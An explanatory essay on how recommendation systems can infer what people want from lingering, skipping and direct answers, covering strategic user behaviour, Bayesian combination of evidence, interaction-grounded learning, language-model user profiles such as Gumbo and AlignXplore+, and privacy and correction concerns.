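People also change their behaviour to try to get better recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 after exclusions. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and a third nothing new. The player actually chose every song at random, so the music couldn't explain any differences between the groups.

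People who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as often as people who thought listening time mattered. What the researchers told people also affected how much listening times varied from song to song. To check whether some participants were just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, the researchers had told only half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end. That half behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests people were trying to get better recommendations for themselves.

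In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Others browsed in a private window or kept separate accounts for different moods. A log from such a person depends on their tastes, how they think the algorithm works and what they want from it later. If a developer announces that dwell time now counts, that person's dwell times may change even if their tastes don't.

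Strategic behaviour can bring attention closer to endorsed preferences. The man who wants to eat less meat may scroll quickly past a beef recipe he would love to read, so that the app won't show him more beef. His skip then reflects the diet he has chosen. If the app inferred that he dislikes beef, it would be wrong about his tastes but would show him the right recipes. When he cooks beef for his father-in-law, he might open the recipes in a private window so that the app won't learn from them. If he doesn't realise that the app measures how long he looks, or forgets when he is hungry, his attention will again reflect what tempts him.

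## How can passive signals be combined with direct questions?

A person who wants an app to stop showing beef could tell it so instead of scrolling past. But people tire of questions, and an app can log thousands of lingers and skips without interrupting anybody. To use both kinds of evidence, a system needs a common scale for how much each linger, skip and answer should change its estimate of what the person wants.

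### One likelihood for each behaviour

Jeon and colleagues provide such a scale by treating each kind of behaviour as a *reward-rational choice*, an often unspoken choice that tends to favour options with higher reward. To interpret a behaviour, a developer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would lead to. For instance, someone who switches off a moving robot could have done nothing instead. Switching it off leaves the robot where it is, while doing nothing lets it finish its route. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of switching it off under any reward function, with a β that can differ between kinds of behaviour.

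If the behaviours are independent once we know the reward r, their probabilities multiply:

P(all the behaviours | r) = P(first | r) · P(second | r) · … · P(last | r)

Bayes' rule turns this into new odds, so a click, a rating and a typed complaint can all count in one calculation.

Taking a behaviour literally can be a mistake. People praise or scold a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat scolding as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. They also suggest that someone's choice of which kind of feedback to give is informative. If a recipe app has a "never show me this" button and a user who knows about it scrolls past a recipe instead, they probably don't dislike it very much.

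Jeon and colleagues don't analyse lingering. If lingering were modelled as a choice, the options would be to stay on an item or move on, and the value of moving on would depend on what the person expects to find next. Staying can also satisfy curiosity without serving any other goal. A developer can measure how often people linger when an item fits their goal and how often they linger when it doesn't, instead of deriving the probability of lingering from such a model.

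### Ten lingers and one answer

Suppose a woman using a recipe app keeps stopping at Ethiopian recipes. Either she wants to cook Ethiopian food or she is merely curious, and the app starts with even odds. If people linger on an item with probability 0.5 when it fits their goal and 0.3 when they are merely curious, each linger multiplies the odds that she wants to cook the food by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. If the app treats the lingers as independent, ten of them raise the odds to about 165 to 1.

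But the ten lingers may share one cause. If the cuisine is new to her, and whatever made her stop at the first recipe was bound to make her stop at the other nine, all ten provide about as much evidence as one, and the odds are only 1.67 to 1. Many real cases presumably fall between this and full independence. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of observations, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a ρ of 0.2, ten lingers count as about 3.6, which gives odds of about 6 to 1.

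The app then asks whether she wants to cook Ethiopian food. If people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, a yes multiplies the odds by 9 (0.9/0.1) and a no divides them by 9.

| How the ten lingers are related | Odds before asking | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 165 to 1 | 1,488 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 6 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| One shared cause | 1.67 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 1 to 5.4 |

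An app that assumes independence is still 95% sure that she wants to cook Ethiopian food after she has said that she doesn't.

The recipes she saw but skipped also affect the odds. If she saw twenty and lingered on ten, each of the other ten multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.7. Even if the lingers are independent, the odds fall from 165:1 to 5.7:1. Recipes she never saw shouldn't change the odds.

### Where the numbers come from

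The probabilities in this example are invented, and a real app would have to estimate them. To start, it should log every item it showed, where the item appeared, how long it was on the screen, and what the person did. If the log leaves out skipped items, a developer can't tell whether the person lingered on ten items out of ten or ten out of twenty.

The app should also randomly choose a small part of what it shows, and record how likely each item was to appear in each place. Random placement provides the propensities for inverse propensity weighting. It also shows how people react to things the app would otherwise have stopped offering them.

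To interpret lingering, the developer needs some people who both browse and say what they want. Suppose the app asks a random sample of users, shortly after they browse, whether particular items fitted what they were looking for. They say yes for 400 items, 200 of which they had lingered on, and no for 600 items, 180 of which they had lingered on. These answers put the probability of lingering at 0.5 for items that fitted and 0.3 for items that didn't.

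The same answers can test whether lingers are independent. If they were, merely curious people would linger on both of two similar items 9% of the time. Suppose these people actually do so 20% of the time, and people with the goal do so 35% of the time. Two lingers then multiply the odds that someone has the goal by 1.75, not by the 2.78 that independence would imply.

The sample has to include items that people skipped. People who ignore the questions may also linger for different reasons from those who answer. The developer needs new estimates whenever the layout changes, and separate estimates for different tasks because the time people spend on useful pages varies so much between tasks. Storing each goal's probability, not just the most likely goal, lets the developer check the result. About 80% of the goals given an 80% probability should turn out to be right.

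Interpreting direct answers also requires a model of how people choose them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's comparisons fit the formula that a reward model assumes. People compared short stretches of a simulated vehicle's journey, which they could judge by the reward collected or by the quality of the decisions. Training people to use one of these standards made their answers fit it closely, but in a follow-up they didn't apply it to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was reliable only for some standards in some settings.

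Wording would matter in a recipe app too. A man who is trying to eat less meat may give opposite answers to "Which dish would you enjoy more?" and "Which dish do you want to cook this month?" If the app is planning his menu, it should ask the second question.

### When to ask

A question is useful if the answer could change what the system does. Suppose the app has to fill the woman's menu with either Ethiopian dishes or her usual ones. At odds of 1.67 to 1, it would choose the Ethiopian dishes and have a 62.5% chance of being right. If it asks first and follows her answer, the chance rises to 90%. The app should ask when that gain of 27.5 percentage points matters more to her than avoiding the interruption.

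At odds of 165 to 1, the app would choose Ethiopian dishes whatever she answered, so asking would seem pointless. An app that wrongly treats each time she lingered as independent evidence will therefore skip the question that could have revealed its mistake.

Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the type of question that should provide the most information about the reward, after allowing for the time it takes the person to answer. In their experiments, it was best to ask for demonstrations first, when the robot had little information, and for comparisons later to refine its estimate. But the most informative question isn't always the most useful. Asking the woman whether she prefers lentils to chickpeas may reveal a lot about her taste but make no difference to the menu if both will be on it.

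### Learning what a person's reactions mean

Calibration depends on some people saying what they want. Interaction-grounded learning is meant to work without this, by learning what people's reactions mean while learning what to offer them. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart speaker whose owner shows pleasure or annoyance in an unusual way. The speaker responds to a request and records the owner's reaction, but it gets no label showing whether the reaction was a good one.

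The method looks for an interpretation of the reactions, and a way of choosing responses, that together make apparent success as much more common as possible than it would be with random responses. Under the method's assumptions, this difference equals

(V − V_random) · D

where V is how often the chosen responses please the person and V_random is how often random ones would. D is the probability of interpreting a reaction as pleasure when the person is pleased, minus the same probability when they aren't. The system can't observe V or D separately, but it can estimate the product from the reactions.

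Suppose random recipes please a cook 10% of the time. A system that interprets every reaction correctly and always pleases the cook scores (1 − 0.1) · 1, or 0.9. A system that interprets every reaction backwards does best by never pleasing the cook, which scores (0 − 0.1) · (−1), or 0.1, so the method favors the correct interpretation. If random recipes pleased the cook half the time, both systems would score 0.5 and the method couldn't distinguish pleasure from annoyance.

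Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't distinguish what people want from its exact opposite. Interaction-grounded learning avoids this problem by making the modest normative assumption that most things chosen at random don't suit people.

The method also assumes that reactions contain information about whether the person is pleased and depend on nothing else about the situation or the response. Dwell time violates the second assumption because people spend longer on long recipes whether or not they like them.

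Xie and colleagues tested the method with images of handwritten digits rather than with people. The program had to name each digit, and its only feedback was a picture of a one if it was right and a zero if it was wrong. It named 82% of the digits correctly, compared with 86% for a program that was told directly whether each guess was right and 91% for one that learned from the correct labels.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows reactions to depend on what the system did, but still assumes that everyone reacts in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) allows people to react differently from one another, but assumes that each person expresses liking, indifference or dislike in the same way for every item.

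Their method uses someone's reaction to estimate which item they had just seen. Suppose an app shows one of twenty recipes at random, so each has a 5% chance of appearing. If every recipe is still about 5% likely once we know the person scrolled on, scrolling on tells us nothing about how they felt. But if knowing that they saved the recipe raises the chance that it was the dal to 30%, their reaction must depend on the recipe. The method counts someone as not indifferent when their reaction more than doubles the probability of the item they saw. This assumes that people are indifferent to most items. To separate liking from disliking, the method also needs some reactions known to be negative, such as presses of a dislike button.

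Those known negatives mattered on a Microsoft service that recommends images. The service's existing system used a reward that engineers had designed by hand through years of trial and error. The method got 34% more dislikes than that system without the known negatives, but performed about as well with them, so it would save engineers a great deal of work. The paper's estimate for the version with known negatives was 7% more dislikes, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% fewer to 27% more. The researchers' own summary, AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), instead reports fewer negative reactions.

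*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later gave the first proof that a personalised method of this kind can approach the best possible choices. But the same person may linger over one recipe because they like it and over another because the instructions are confusing. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that the problem becomes intractable if reactions can depend arbitrarily on both the person and the item.

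### Inferring goals from everything on a screen

Language models can use much more context than how often someone lingers. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a program that tracks what someone does on their computer and writes short statements about them, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. From a wedding invitation, for example, it might infer that the person needs to rent a suit.

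When new evidence arrives, the program looks up related statements and revises them. In one example, it has recorded with a confidence of 6 that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. When the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the program rewrites the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and raises the confidence to 10. A language model makes this judgement without explicitly calculating whether the two observations share a cause.

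Shaikh and colleagues tested the program on the last 200 emails of 18 people and on the screens of five people over five days. Participants judged whether samples of the statements were accurate. The *Brier score* in the table is the average squared difference between the program's confidence, as a probability, and the outcome (1 if the statement was accurate, 0 if not), so lower is better.

| | Emails | Screens |
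|---|---|---|
| Accurate statements | 76% | 79% |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Brier score if every statement had the same confidence, equal to the share that were accurate | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The researchers call the program well calibrated, but its confidence scores were barely better than this constant for emails and clearly worse for screens. The comparison favors the constant, because setting it requires knowing the accuracy in advance. Most of the program's error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much, and every email statement with a confidence of 10 was accurate. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because a program can be accurate by stating the obvious. Simpler versions that couldn't look up earlier statements were about as accurate on emails, although participants preferred the full version's statements.

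The screen study used Gumbo, an assistant based on these statements. Gumbo inferred which video game characters interested one participant from where they paused or replayed a stream, then suggested other streamers who played those characters. The participant later watched some of these streamers.

Gumbo also has a rule for when to interrupt. It shows a suggestion if

P > C_useless / (B + C_useless + C_missed)

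where P is the probability that the user would value the suggestion and B is the benefit if they do. The two costs are those of showing a useless suggestion and of missing a useful one. If B is 4, a useless suggestion costs 5 and a missed one costs 1, P has to be above 50%. But a language model estimates all four numbers, and so many suggestions passed the test that the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions as strong or excellent. One thought that Gumbo should check with the user when it was unsure of a statement, instead of just assuming it.

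### Turning choices into a written profile

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) start from a narrower record of what someone chose and what they rejected or ignored. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, they train a language model, AlignXplore+, to turn this record into a written description of the person's preferences. Another language model uses the description to predict the person's later choices, and training rewards descriptions that make the predictions more accurate.

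Descriptions based on news clicks helped predict 71% of choices between two news articles, but only 51% of choices between chatbot answers, barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that news clicks contain too little detail to predict which answers someone will prefer. Descriptions based on preferred answers, by contrast, helped predict 75% of news choices. The researchers had to simulate people with both kinds of history by combining datasets, so real people's preferences may carry over less well.

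Liu and colleagues also tested removing everything the person had rejected or ignored. Accuracy at choosing between answers fell from 75% to 64%, while accuracy for news and books stayed at about 79%. People had compared the rejected answers with the ones they chose, but they may never have looked at some of the ignored articles, which could explain why removing those articles made so little difference.

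### Consent and correction

A program that observes someone's screen will see things they never meant to share. Shaikh and colleagues therefore added a step in which a language model checks whether the person would expect to share each piece of information, judging by what they have shared before. In the email study, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. One was surprised that the program named their friends, who hadn't agreed to take part. In the screen study, the check wrongly treated a participant's conversations about a sensitive topic as permission to store inferences about it.

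Consenting once at installation may not be enough, since two of the five participants in the screen study sometimes forgot that Gumbo was running. Where the data goes also matters. Shaikh and colleagues recommend running such programs on the user's own computer or private servers, although their studies used servers that the research team controlled. One participant said they would never have installed Gumbo without knowing and trusting the researcher.

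Letting people read what a system has inferred can reveal mistakes. One participant found that the program had inferred, with fairly high confidence, that a phishing email reflected their own interests. Gumbo's users can edit, delete or add statements, and users could do the same with the written profiles from AlignXplore+. But some people don't want to see every inference. One participant would have hidden statements about their abilities even if they were true, although another felt validated when Gumbo inferred their stress about unread emails.

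An accurate statement about a person may also describe a habit they want to change. Shaikh and colleagues joke that Gumbo could help someone cancel meetings with their adviser to make more time for ice cream. A user who adds "I want to finish my paper first" tells the system about a goal that their browsing may never show.

Gumbo treats a thumbs-down or a typed comment on a suggestion like any other observation and lets the language model set its weight, so later browsing could outweigh what the person said. If the woman deletes the statement that she wants to cook Ethiopian food and then lingers on another Ethiopian recipe, the program might write it again. A safer system would keep her correction until she changes it, and ask her when her browsing conflicts with it.
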